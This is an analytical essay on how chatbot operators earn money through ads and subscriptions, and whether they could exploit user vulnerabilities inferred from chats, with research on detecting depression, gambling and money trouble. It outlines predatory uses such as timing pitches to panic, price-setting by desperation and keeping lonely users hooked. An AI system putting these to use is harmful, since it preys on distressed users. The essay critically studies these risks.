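# Should conversational assistants act commercially on vulnerabilities they infer in their users?

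## How conversational assistants earn money from what users say

Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT, Meta AI, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose chatbots that run on large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in its October 2026 announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that more than 1.2 billion people use the assistant each week. People ask assistants to fix code and plan holidays, and they also tell them about debts, illnesses and failing marriages. *Claude is a space to think*, a February 2026 statement by Claude's maker, Anthropic, reports that an appreciable portion of conversations with Claude concern sensitive or deeply personal matters, and argues that people reveal more in a chat than in a search query.

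Some of what users reveal indicates how easily someone could take advantage of them. A vulnerability is a condition or situation that makes a person easier to harm, or less able to judge or refuse an offer. It may last for years, like an addiction, or only days, like an empty bank account before payday. A user who writes "I have depression" has disclosed a vulnerability. The system infers one when it concludes that depression is likely because a user writes about waking at four and no longer wanting to see friends. Inferred vulnerability also covers cases where software never draws that conclusion but treats people who write this way differently because similar people bought more of something in the past.

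The dispute is over the commercial use of inferred vulnerabilities, meaning any use that helps bring in revenue for the assistant's operator or an advertiser. The strength of the operator's incentive to use them this way depends on how it gets paid.

### Four sources of revenue

Subscriptions and usage fees are the simplest source of revenue. A person pays a monthly fee for a stronger model or more messages, and a firm pays for staff accounts or for the amount of text its own software sends through the model. Anthropic relies on payments of this kind. OpenAI also collects them, and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising beside them as one "pillar" of the business. What a subscriber confides during a paid month earns the operator nothing extra, since a user who discusses insomnia pays the same fee as one who needs help with a spreadsheet. But the operator wants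 both to renew, so it has a commercial interest in their habits even without advertisers.

A second source of revenue is ads placed alongside answers. ChatGPT shows them to adults on its Free plan and its low-cost Go plan, in a labelled box below the reply. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, people on the Free plan can turn the ads off if they accept fewer messages and features. The industry survey in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot also carries paid ads separate from the reply, and that Google sells space above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results.

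EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ads are selected for ChatGPT conversations. Software separate from the model that writes the reply turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It uses these to look for ads close in meaning to the conversation. A language model interprets the conversation and proposes candidate ads. Filters remove ads that break a rule, duplicate another ad or have used up their budget. An auction picks the winner and sets the price, and a final check can suppress an ad that does not suit the conversation. A different model then writes a neutral introduction to the chosen ad.

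According to OpenAI's guide for ad buyers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, advertisers write "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations in which their product might be relevant, and set the most they will pay. They can pay for views or clicks, and can have the system aim for conversions, which are purchases, sign-ups or other actions the advertiser wants. OpenAI suggests an opening bid of $3 to $5 a click.

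The guide calls the mechanism a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the textbook version, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by an estimate of its relevance, often the chance of a click. The highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. Suppose a meal-kit firm bids $4 a click for an ad with a 1% chance of a click, and a grocery service bids $3 for an ad with a 2% chance. The scores are 4 cents and 6 cents, so the grocery service wins. It pays $2 a click, the bid at which the two scores would be equal.

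Anything that helps predict a click is worth money to the operator. At $2 a click, an ad with a 2% chance of being clicked earns 4 cents on average each time it appears, and one with a 4% chance earns 8. If people frightened about their rent click on loan offers more often than other people do, a system tuned to clicks will come to favour loan offers in their chats unless somebody prevents it, even if no engineer writes a rule about fear. OpenAI says its system aims to maximise value for users as well as advertisers, but clicks and purchases are far easier to count than whether a purchase was a good idea. OpenAI reports that most campaigns on ChatGPT already pay by the click or aim at outcomes. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that one measurement firm found WeightWatchers' cost per new customer was 15.3% lower on ChatGPT than its benchmark for paid search.

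The third source would be the sponsored recommendation, a product that the assistant favours in its own answer because someone pays for it. Critics worry most about this form because the user cannot tell the advice from the selling. OpenAI and Anthropic both rule it out, though researchers have studied it, for instance in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). OpenAI is meanwhile testing a similar format. *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, introduces "Sponsored Agents", in which the user clicks an ad and starts a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. This is more honest than a hidden endorsement because the user chooses to enter and the seller's role is disclosed. But it is still a persuasive conversation with a party that wants a sale, one click away from the chat in which the user described the problem.

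Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses the fourth source, conversation data that shapes ads on other services. People can chat with Meta AI by text or voice inside those apps, and Meta uses what they say to help choose the posts and ads they see elsewhere. MacRumors' *Your Meta AI Chats Will Soon Influence the Ads You See* (2025) gives an example of the kind Meta uses, in which someone who talks with the assistant about hiking will see ads for hiking boots, as if they had liked a page about hiking. Meta shares the data across all the products a person has linked in one account centre. Users can limit ads on particular topics, but they can keep their chats out of the system only by not using the assistant. The assistant's reply may contain no ad, and when a related ad appears later in another app, the user has little chance of connecting it with the conversation.

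### Contextual and profile-based advertising

Contextual advertising matches ads to the subject of the current conversation. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for help choosing a mattress and sees a mattress ad. Profile-based advertising matches ads to stored information about the person, including past conversations. Meta's system is profile-based, while ChatGPT's can be either. With personalisation on, OpenAI may draw on past chats, saved memories of the user, and ads the user has clicked or hidden. With it off, OpenAI says it uses the current chat and basic facts such as language and general location.

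OpenAI does not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and Pogorelec describes a version in which the company asks users to opt in before personalisation begins. OpenAI also now offers advertisers "custom audiences", a term that in online advertising usually means lists of people the advertiser already knows.

Privacy advocates have long treated contextual advertising as the milder kind, and their reasoning is sound for an ordinary website but weaker for a chat. A sports page shows every reader an ad for running shoes, so nobody needs a file on the reader. In a chat, the context is the user's own account of their life. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) presents this to marketers as a selling point: instead of typing a few keywords, people explain "what matters to them, and the constraints they face". A constraint may be a small kitchen,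 or having £40 to last until Friday. A thread that someone has kept going for months is a single "current conversation", so an ad chosen from that thread alone can rest on as much personal detail as many stored profiles hold.

### The turn to advertising

Microsoft had tried ads in Copilot some years before 2025, but that year chatbot advertising grew in scale. In autumn, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use conversations with Meta AI to personalise ads in most of the world, excluding the European Union, Britain and South Korea for the time being. It said it would not use conversations about health, sexual orientation, political views and a few other subjects. The move surprised few people in the industry. Advertising brings in about 98% of Meta's revenue, which analysts then projected at $196 billion for the year (Nusca, 2025, *Meta to use users’ AI chatbot conversations to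 personalize ads*).

OpenAI followed on 9 February 2026, when it started showing ads to logged-in adults in the United States. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see chats, and that no ads would appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics. The ads reached Canada, Australia and New Zealand in mid-April, according to thekeyword.co, and by 11 August they were running in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. They reached 31 European countries later that month. On 21 October OpenAI added 26 more countries, for a total of 89, and said that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

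Ad revenue grew at a similar pace, from a reported annualised rate of about $100 million in late March to $1 billion (roughly $83 million a month) by 31 August. OpenAI's goals are $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). The 2030 goal is a hundred times the August rate and about half of Meta's 2025 ad revenue. An OpenAI executive has said that 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent", according to eMarketer's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. If that is right, 80% show none in a given week, and a company with OpenAI's revenue goals has a strong reason to look for selling opportunities in conversations that are not about shopping.

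Anthropic has declined to put ads in Claude. In a statement that Vice dates to 4 February 2026, five days before ChatGPT's first ads, it promised that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers will not influence Claude's replies. The company gives two main reasons. The first is that ads could affect advice. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant with no ads to sell explores stress, surroundings and habits, while an ad-supported one has "an additional consideration", which is whether the conversation is a chance for a transaction. The second is that even ads kept strictly separate from the answers reward the operator when users spend more time and return often, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic admits that more transparent or opt-in kinds of advertising might avoid some of these problems, but it worries that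 advertising tends to spread once a company depends on it.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the statement. It timed the statement with a television campaign that PPC Land, a trade publication, called a direct competitive attack on OpenAI's business model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that the commercials were "clearly dishonest" because OpenAI would never run ads in the way they showed. He added that Anthropic serves "an expensive product to rich people", whereas ads let OpenAI offer its product free to far more people. His point about access is a real consideration, especially for people who are short of money, who are also among the most exposed to predatory offers. Anthropic does have a free tier, but it could reverse its policy against ads, and it promises in the statement only to explain its reasons if it revisits the choice.

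### Three cases

A tenant tells an assistant that they are behind on rent and asks how to get through the month. They have disclosed only the arrears, but a system could try to estimate from their wording whether they have savings, whether a bank would still lend to them, and how close they are to panic. Good advice would probably cover talking to the landlord, public benefits and free debt counselling. A high-cost lender would pay well to advertise below that advice.

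The second case is close to Anthropic's example. A person describes weeks of bad sleep and low mood but asks only about sleep. Depression is one possible explanation, and the person has not mentioned it, perhaps because it has not occurred to them. Whether they see a mattress ad may depend on whether the software classifies the request as shopping or health.

In the third case, a person who has quit gambling asks for weekend ideas. The gambling came up in a conversation some weeks ago but not in today's request. A contextual system has only the leisure question to go on, so it could advertise a casino resort by accident. A profile-based system could use the earlier conversation to avoid that ad or to choose it on purpose. A user who turns personalisation off to prevent deliberate targeting also loses the protection against accidental ads.

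### Six uses of an inferred vulnerability

Once a system has inferred a vulnerability, or behaves as if it had, the operator can use the inference in at least six ways. Some are common practice, and others are still hypothetical.

1. Protective use. The operator withholds an ad, softens a reply or points to free help. OpenAI says its placement guardrails help keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable" and other unsuitable contexts, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*. For the person with low mood, this might mean no ad at all and a gentle suggestion to see a doctor.

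2. Offering a paid product that meets the need. The sleeper sees an ad for a sound course of therapy for insomnia, or the tenant sees one for a cheap loan from a credit union. The product helps, and the person might not have found it alone. Much depends on whether the answer above the ad also mentions the free alternatives.

3. Choosing the moment or the wording of a pitch to fit the weakness. The product may be exactly the same as in use 2. The difference is that the loan offer waits until the tenant writes that the landlord has just called, and then promises money in five minutes with no questions. Here the inference helps to get past the person's judgement, where in use 2 it helped to find something suitable.

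4. Setting a price by it. Lenders ordinarily charge more to people who are less likely to repay, because lending to them costs more. This use is something else: the price goes up because the system has concluded that the tenant is too desperate or too tired to compare offers. The seller's costs have not changed.

5. Using it to keep the person talking or subscribed. A lonely or sleepless user may return every night if the replies are warm enough and always end on a question. No advertiser need be involved. OpenAI says that it does not optimise for time spent, and Anthropic counts the pull towards doing so among its reasons for refusing ads, but a company that lives on subscriptions gains from a dependent user as well.

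6. Storing it or passing it to others. An inference made for one purpose can outlive it, in the assistant's memory of the user or in somebody else's records.

The sixth use is the hardest for a user to notice. OpenAI says that advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and never chats or memories, but advertisers can still learn about users indirectly. A lender, for example, can write context hints about debt for one group of ads and, according to the guide for buyers, add tracking tags to the links. When someone reaches its site through one of those links, the lender can record that they have probably just been talking about money trouble, without seeing the chat. A user who messages an advertiser through an ad gives it those messages directly.

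Wang and Shafiq (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, argue that advertising gives chatbot companies a growing incentive to track people, both to choose ads and to learn what people do after seeing one. To examine what data chatbot websites send out, they recorded the sites' network traffic while entering the prompt "pregnancy test near me", which combines a health topic with a location. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who had asked assistants about sexual and reproductive health feared that companies would use what they had said to target them with ads for related products.

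Uses 2 to 6 are commercial whenever they bring in revenue, and protective use can also have commercial motives. OpenAI's guide for buyers describes its safeguards for sensitive chats under "Brand safety", because most companies do not want their name to appear in a distressed user's chat. In the chats that advertisers want to avoid, their interests match the user's. Their interests conflict in a chat like the tenant's, where distress makes the customer valuable to a lender. Protective use also needs the same detection as the other uses. Software that recognises a frightened tenant in order to withhold a loan ad could use the same inference to show one, so a rule against making the inference at all would prevent both uses.

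## What it means to infer a vulnerability, and how well it can be done

A person is vulnerable when some condition makes them easier to harm, or less able to judge or refuse an offer, than they would be without it. Suppose a lender offers a loan at 400% a year to a tenant who is behind on rent. If the tenant accepts the loan but would have refused it with the rent paid, the arrears make them vulnerable to that lender.

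Vulnerability in this sense requires both a need and someone able to exploit it. Hunger makes a sandwich hard to refuse, but at the usual price the sandwich is good for the buyer. A hungry person is vulnerable to a seller who has the only sandwich for miles and can charge £50 for it. The central idea of *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, is that people are vulnerable to particular agents with respect to particular interests. Goodin argued that such dependence itself creates duties, even where nobody has promised anything. If he is right, an assistant's operator owes the tenant some care simply because its choice of ad can do them real damage.

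### Groups, layers and moments

Rules for medical research traditionally listed vulnerable groups, such as children, prisoners and people with mental disorders. A list is easy to apply, and an outsider can check whether a company or hospital has followed it. But it covers some people who need no protection and leaves out others who do, such as a tenant with a decent job whose salary is late.

The bioethicist Florencia Luna objected to such lists in *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability: Layers Not Labels* (2009). Luna argued that vulnerability comes in layers, which a person can acquire and lose one at a time. The tenant has one layer because of the arrears, another if they have never borrowed before, and another at two in the morning, when no debt adviser is available. A night-time advice line would remove only the last layer.

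*Vulnerability: New Essays in Ethics and Feminist Philosophy* (2014), edited by Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds, sorts vulnerabilities by source. Some are inherent in having a body and needing other people. Others come from a person's situation. A third kind, called pathogenic, comes from a harmful relationship or a remedy that makes matters worse. An assistant could easily become a source of this last kind, for example when a lonely person turns to it for comfort, comes to trust it, and buys what it recommends because of that trust.

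Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, offer some evidence on who might be drawn in. They showed 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot conversation about a school group that ignores a student's ideas. In one, the chatbot was warm and promised always to be there; in the other, it was supportive but explained that software has no feelings. Adolescents who preferred the warm version reported more stress and anxiety, and worse relationships with family and friends, than the others. Preferring one transcript to another does not establish dependence, and adults may differ. But the result fits Luna's account better than it fits a list of vulnerable groups, because the same friendly wording appealed more to adolescents who were having a harder time.

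In *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022), Natali Helberger and colleagues argue that digital vulnerability is universal. Online sellers collect data on each customer and keep adjusting the environment in which that customer chooses, so anyone may be susceptible at some moment, and the seller is well placed to find that moment. But a term that covers everyone may not help a company or regulator decide whom to protect first. Someone in a gambling relapse has a stronger claim to protection than a well-paid insomniac shopping for pillows.

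These positions can be reconciled, because everyone has weak moments, but some people have many more of them, with worse consequences. A company should probably keep its list of vulnerable groups, because outsiders can hold it to a list. But the list is not enough, because a system that optimizes for clicks will also find the weak moments of people outside those groups.

### Traits, states and circumstances

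A trait, such as proneness to addiction, can persist for decades. A state, such as panic or craving, may pass within the hour. A circumstance, such as an empty bank account, is external to the person and lasts until their situation changes. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on sales assistants that uses differences of this kind, with customer messages written in matched pairs that differ by one sentence. One pair varies a circumstance: the customer says either that money is extremely tight or that it is not an issue. Another varies a state: the customer is either too anxious to think straight or calm. The remaining pairs vary how much the customer knows about the product and whether they have anyone to talk to.

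The tenant's arrears are a circumstance, but an ad that promises money in five minutes works mainly on the panic they cause. The person who quit gambling has a lasting disposition and, as far as anybody knows, no craving today. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds would call this a dispositional vulnerability, which a casino ad could turn into an occurrent (present) one. The sleeper with low mood is harder to classify, because episodes of depression usually last weeks or months, longer than a state but shorter than a trait, and may return.

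These differences affect how quickly an inference goes out of date. If a system correctly infers on Monday that a user is panicking and stores that conclusion, the record is probably false by Thursday. A record of an addiction may stay accurate for years, which makes it more useful to both a protective filter and a casino.

### Disclosed, inferred and merely acted upon

A system merely acts on a vulnerability when its behaviour varies with the vulnerability but no part of the system has inferred it. A tester can detect this by changing only the evidence of the vulnerability and comparing the outputs over many runs.

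Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, ran such a test on medical advice. Every message described the same two weeks of headache, blurred vision and nausea, and three models had to choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. When the message also explicitly mentioned poverty or wealth, all three tended to send poorer patients to the emergency room more often, though the difference was small for GPT-5.4-mini. When the message gave only a US postal code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable difference between poor and rich areas, but Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the emergency room for 75% of patients from poor areas and 64% of patients from rich ones. None of Gemini's 2,100 explanations mentioned income, cost or location. Instructing it to ignore where patients live roughly halved the gap.

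The shift here was, if anything, protective, because anyone with these symptoms needs urgent care. But an ad system could similarly shift towards loan offers for the same postal codes, and the model's stated reasons would not reveal it.

An assistant can also reveal a vulnerability to others without naming it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the stored memories of invented users, including records that pointed to a sensitive matter such as diabetes, pregnancy or money trouble. The models then answered routine messages about hotels, flights and dinners, and a separate model that saw only the exchange tried to guess the secret. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol never named the condition. But in about 25% of cases, after a correction for lucky guesses, the separate model identified it within three guesses from at least one of five replies, because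 the assistant had mentioned a need such as low-salt food or a fridge for medicine. A merchant dealing with a customer's assistant could learn things this way that the customer never chose to share.

Each of the three cases mixes these categories. An assistant would infer the tenant's desperation and the sleeper's depression from something milder that each of them disclosed. It would retrieve the former gambler's old remark from memory, but would have to infer that a casino would still tempt them. An ad system that learns only from clicks might act on all of this without recording any of it.

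Accuracy also depends heavily on whether people have stated the problem. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) interviewed 110 people at a university twice in one sitting, first about their life history and then about the symptoms of depression. They had language models estimate each person's symptoms from one interview or the other. GPT-4 Turbo's total scores had a correlation with the interviewers' scores of 0.90 when it used the symptom interview and 0.57 when it used the life history, where 1 would be perfect. When it identified a particular symptom from the life history, it was right only 37% of the time. Much of the 0.90 correlation arose because the model was scoring answers to the same questions that the interviewers had scored. The two interviews predicted scores on a separate questionnaire equally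 well, with correlations of about 0.54.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, use "disclosure" for what a user communicates and "exposure" for what a system can recover. They generated 240 conversations between a chatbot and simulated users, each based on a real profile from a US health survey and instructed to keep personal details private. From a single conversation, GPT-5.4 recovered about 7 of 21 facts about the person on its first guess. It correctly identified past or present mental health conditions in over 90% of conversations. The second figure is too high for real life because the simulated users talked about their symptoms far more than real people do. Their level of depression came up in 86% of the conversations, compared with 27% of real counselling sessions.

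### Personal attributes and money

*Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Robin Staab and colleagues, prompted much of the modern interest in this kind of inference. They collected 520 Reddit profiles and asked language models to infer eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95% of the time. Human labellers had supplied the correct answers by studying the same profiles, so the test measured how well a model matches a careful human reader on facts that the text reveals. It provides little evidence of how well a model can infer facts about people whose posts don't reveal them. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar accuracy of 86.7% on a benchmark of synthetic posts, with a system that also identifies the posts behind each guess.

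Personal traits are harder to infer from real chat histories. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, obtained complete ChatGPT histories from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, 1.24 million messages in all. About a third of the messages contained personal information. Roughly 2% of all messages touched on wealth or salary, and 4% on mood or personality. The researchers used an open model, Llama 3.3, to estimate the monthly income of 212 of the Indian users. Its F1 score was 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Estimates from the same people's Google searches scored slightly higher, at 0.62.

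Wang and colleagues had even less success with finances. GPT-5.4 found enough evidence to estimate a user's income relative to the poverty line in only 8 of the 240 conversations, and its first guess was right in 3 of those 8. The conversations were about mood, so this was a weak test of inferring finances. *The AI Gap* (2025) shows some signal in ordinary requests, since the length and concreteness of 6,482 prompts from British and American users differed by social class. But an average difference between classes is not enough to identify a poor individual, and even a correct guess about income does not show whether that person is behind on rent.

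Some developers want this kind of inference. *Everyone is unique* (2026), a study of automated debt collection, includes a prompt that has a language model grade a debtor's financial literacy from 1 to 5 based on their conversation with the collector. The collector could respond to a low grade by explaining the debt more clearly or by bargaining harder. Researchers have tested the detection of money trouble much less than that of depression, and the results so far suggest that assistants learn about money trouble mainly because people tell them.

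### Depression and problem gambling

Studies of depression detection usually report an AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen depressed person a higher score than a randomly chosen person who is not depressed. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. In an early study, *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues examined 683 emergency-department patients who shared their Facebook posts, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression on file. Their model reached 0.69 using only posts from before the diagnosis, and 0.72 when those posts were limited to the last six months before the diagnosis.

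The later studies mostly test their detectors against the PHQ, a short questionnaire about the past two weeks on which a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression symptoms. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation of an ordinary assistant, because it links the PHQ scores of 766 people to their full ChatGPT histories. People who scored 10 or more talked about mental health more often (5.7% of their conversations, against 3.1%) and used ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. But the best detector reached an AUC of only 0.591, which the researchers call too weak for screening.

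That number probably understates what an assistant's operator could achieve, because the detector counted words in categories such as pronouns and expressions of anxiety instead of using a language model to read the conversations. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 1,108 recorded visits to family doctors. On the patients' words alone, word counting scored 0.56, and an open language model with no special training scored 0.74. The language model scored 0.77 when the doctors' words were included, and 0.68 on only the first 128 tokens of patient speech, roughly a hundred words.

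Accuracy is higher again when people have come to talk about their feelings. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, trained a model on conversations with Ash, a mental-health app. Using a week of chat, the model achieved an AUC of 0.88 on 422 users it had not seen. It identified 92% of users who scored above the cutoff for depressive symptoms (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 64% of the rest (specificity). Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, ran the study and has an interest in the result. The sample was also unusual, since 82% of the users scored above the cutoff, and the model learned to overestimate severity. It placed only one of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms in the right severity band.

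For an operator like OpenAI, the realistic figure today is between 0.59 and 0.88, and it will vary with what a user talks about. It should rise, because the detectors in these studies are weaker than the best current models. But the questionnaire also sets a limit, since Tieleman and colleagues found that what users said in chat contradicted their answers on the form in about 10% of cases.

Problem gambling has proved harder to detect. In a 2025 contest, 13 teams tried to separate high-risk from low-risk gamblers by their posts on Telegram and Twitch. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (Thompson and Errecalde, 2025) describes the winning entry, which classified 57% of 160 people correctly, when guessing would have got about half. The posts averaged fewer than ten words, and everyone in the sample gambled to some degree. Telling gamblers from people who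 never gamble would be much easier, and that might be enough for a casino seeking customers. The finer distinction would be useful to a protective filter, but a cautious filter could drop casino ads for anyone who mentions gambling.

### How many users show distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% meant over a million people. At today's 1.2 billion users, the same share would be 1.8 million. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) puts the weekly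 number of conversations about suicide at several times the volume of the US crisis line, 988.

Those are only the acute cases that OpenAI's own methods can detect. Over a year, many more people would have at least one such week. Ordinary depression is far more common still. In Sehgal and colleagues' sample, 195 of 766 people scored above the cutoff, though they were volunteers from a paid survey site and may not resemble other users.

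### The arithmetic of error

Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users and 5% of them are depressed, close to the World Health Organization's estimate for adults worldwide. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 40,000 of the 50,000 depressed users and miss 10,000. It would also wrongly flag 10% of the other 950,000, or 95,000 people. Only about 30% of the 135,000 flagged users would be depressed.

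In general, if *p* is the share of users who are depressed, the share of correct flags is

sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

When *p* is small, false alarms from the large healthy group outnumber the correct flags. No detector in the studies above reached 90% specificity at its reported setting. The table applies the studies' results to the same million users. The specificities for the doctor visits and the ChatGPT histories are calculated from the other published figures.

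| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Users flagged | Of whom depressed | Depressed users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary example | 80% | 90% | 135,000 | 40,000 (30%) | 10,000 |
| Mental-health app chats | 92% | 64% | 388,000 | 46,000 (12%) | 4,000 |
| Doctor visits | 74% | 67% | 351,000 | 37,000 (11%) | 13,000 |
| ChatGPT histories | 49% | 68% | 330,000 | 24,000 (7%) | 26,000 |

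These are rough projections. Specificity might be better among ordinary users, because a healthy person who asks only about spreadsheets is easier to recognize as healthy than one who has downloaded a therapy app. But a depressed person who asks only about spreadsheets is easier to miss. The operator can also change the threshold to reduce one kind of error, which increases the other.

Which error is worse depends on what the operator does with the list. Suppose it withholds ads from flagged users and mentions free help. The 95,000 people wrongly flagged in the imaginary example see one ad fewer and may find the suggestion patronising. If each ad would have earned 4 cents, the operator loses $3,800. The 10,000 people the filter misses see the same ads as everyone else, which could seriously harm a few of them. So an operator trying to protect users should accept many false alarms in order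 to catch more of the people in trouble. Flagging more people does intrude further on privacy, since European law can treat the filter's guesses about mental health as health data even when they are wrong.

If the operator uses the same list to time a sales pitch for when people are least able to resist it, the correct flags do the most damage, because they expose 40,000 depressed people to the pitch. The 10,000 whom the detector misses are spared. Most of the 95,000 people flagged by mistake will ignore a pitch that does not fit them, but some may start to believe that they are ill and pay for treatment they do not need. Greater accuracy therefore makes this predatory use more harmful, even though it improves the protective system. An ad for a good course of therapy falls between the two, since a correct flag might bring real help to someone who would not have looked for it.

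A list with 70% false alarms can still be useful to a seller. Suppose depressed people click on a certain ad 4% of the time and others 2%. If the ad gets clicks from 2.1% of viewers when everyone sees it, it gets about 2.6% when only flagged users do, an improvement of nearly a quarter. The seller can also target only the clearest cases. *DepressLLM* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.789 for a model that detects depression from personal narratives, and 0.904 on the cases where the model's confidence was above 95%. A protective filter cannot be limited to the clearest cases, because it has to cover the unclear ones too.

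The errors also fall unevenly across groups. Llama 3.3 misclassified half of the women in Zaman and Garimella's sample as men, often because they asked about technical subjects, and it got the age group wrong for everyone over 45. Tieleman and colleagues collected earlier results, including those of a model that Sunny Rai and colleagues trained on the Facebook posts of white Americans. Its depression estimates had a correlation of 0.39 with the true scores for white users and 0.13 for Black users. A seller who used this model to target distressed users would lose some sales, but a filter that used it to protect them from ads would miss many distressed Black users and shield a smaller share of them than of distressed white users.

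## How much persuasion gains from knowing the person

Suppose a system correctly infers that a tenant is behind on rent and close to panic. A simple loan offer with a low monthly payment would attract customers from almost any audience, so the inference's value to a lender is how much more likely this tenant is to borrow when the ad is tailored to them.

To measure how much knowing a person helps, researchers have to keep the persuader the same and change only what it knows about that person. Many studies change something else as well. The result also depends on what the tailored message is compared with. Introverts may prefer an ad written for introverts to one written for extraverts, but part of the difference is that the extraverted ad puts them off. An ad written for everybody is a fairer comparison because that is what the seller would otherwise use.

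A seller can use information about people to choose what to offer them or how to pitch it. For example, a pet shop might advertise cat food only to cat owners, or warn an anxious owner that cheap food shortens a cat's life. Tailoring the offer is clearly profitable, but researchers disagree about the pitch, mostly over how much tailoring it helps.

### Ads matched to personality

The best-known field test is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used Likes, the pages and topics that users had marked with approval. They matched Likes to personality scores using a database from an old personality-test app. People who liked "Stargate", for instance, tended to be introverted.

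In the largest of three campaigns, a British beauty retailer advertised to women whose Likes suggested they were introverts or extraverts. Some saw an ad written for their own type and others saw one for the opposite type. An ad for extraverts read "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and one for introverts read "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Over seven days the campaign reached 3.13 million women and brought in 390 purchases. Matched ads got no more clicks than mismatched ones, but they produced 54% more purchases per woman reached.

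The other two campaigns promoted phone apps. One matched ads for a crossword app to people's openness, a preference for novelty over convention. The other showed ads for a puzzle game to players of similar games, who were mostly introverted, and compared the usual ad ("Ready? FIRE!") with a gentler one that began "Phew! Hard day?" The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Product | Comparison | Purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached | Relative gain | Extra per 100,000 |
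|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | Matched ad against opposite ad | 15.1 against 9.8 | 54% | 5 |
| Crossword app | Matched ad against opposite ad | 661 against 507 | 30% | 154 |
| Puzzle game | Tailored ad against usual ad | 374 against 324 | 15% | 50 |

The product with the largest relative gain had the smallest absolute gain. If a purchase rate rises from 1.0% to 1.5%, the relative gain is 50% and the absolute gain is half a percentage point, or 500 extra sales per 100,000 viewers. The beauty retailer's relative gain was about the same, but its starting purchase rate was so low that matching the ads added one purchase for roughly every 19,000 women. The gain was still worthwhile, since each sale cost the retailer about £8 in advertising with matched ads and £10 to £16 with mismatched ones.

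The starting rate matters even more when the product can do harm. Matz and colleagues warned that a casino could use their method on people with traits linked to pathological gambling. Suppose 5% of such people would respond to an ordinary casino ad. The same 50% gain would then bring in 2,500 more gamblers per 100,000 people. A technique that hardly affects the average shopper could therefore do damage in a group already inclined to respond.

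### Who decided which ad people saw?

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected, in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity* (2018), that nobody had assigned the ads at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in sales can be attributed to the ads. Here, the researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's software decided which members of an audience saw each ad, selecting people who were likely to respond. *The A-B Test Deception* calls this "divergent delivery", meaning that each ad goes to its own optimised mix of users. If the matched ad happened to reach keener buyers of cosmetics, it would have sold more even if the matching had no effect.

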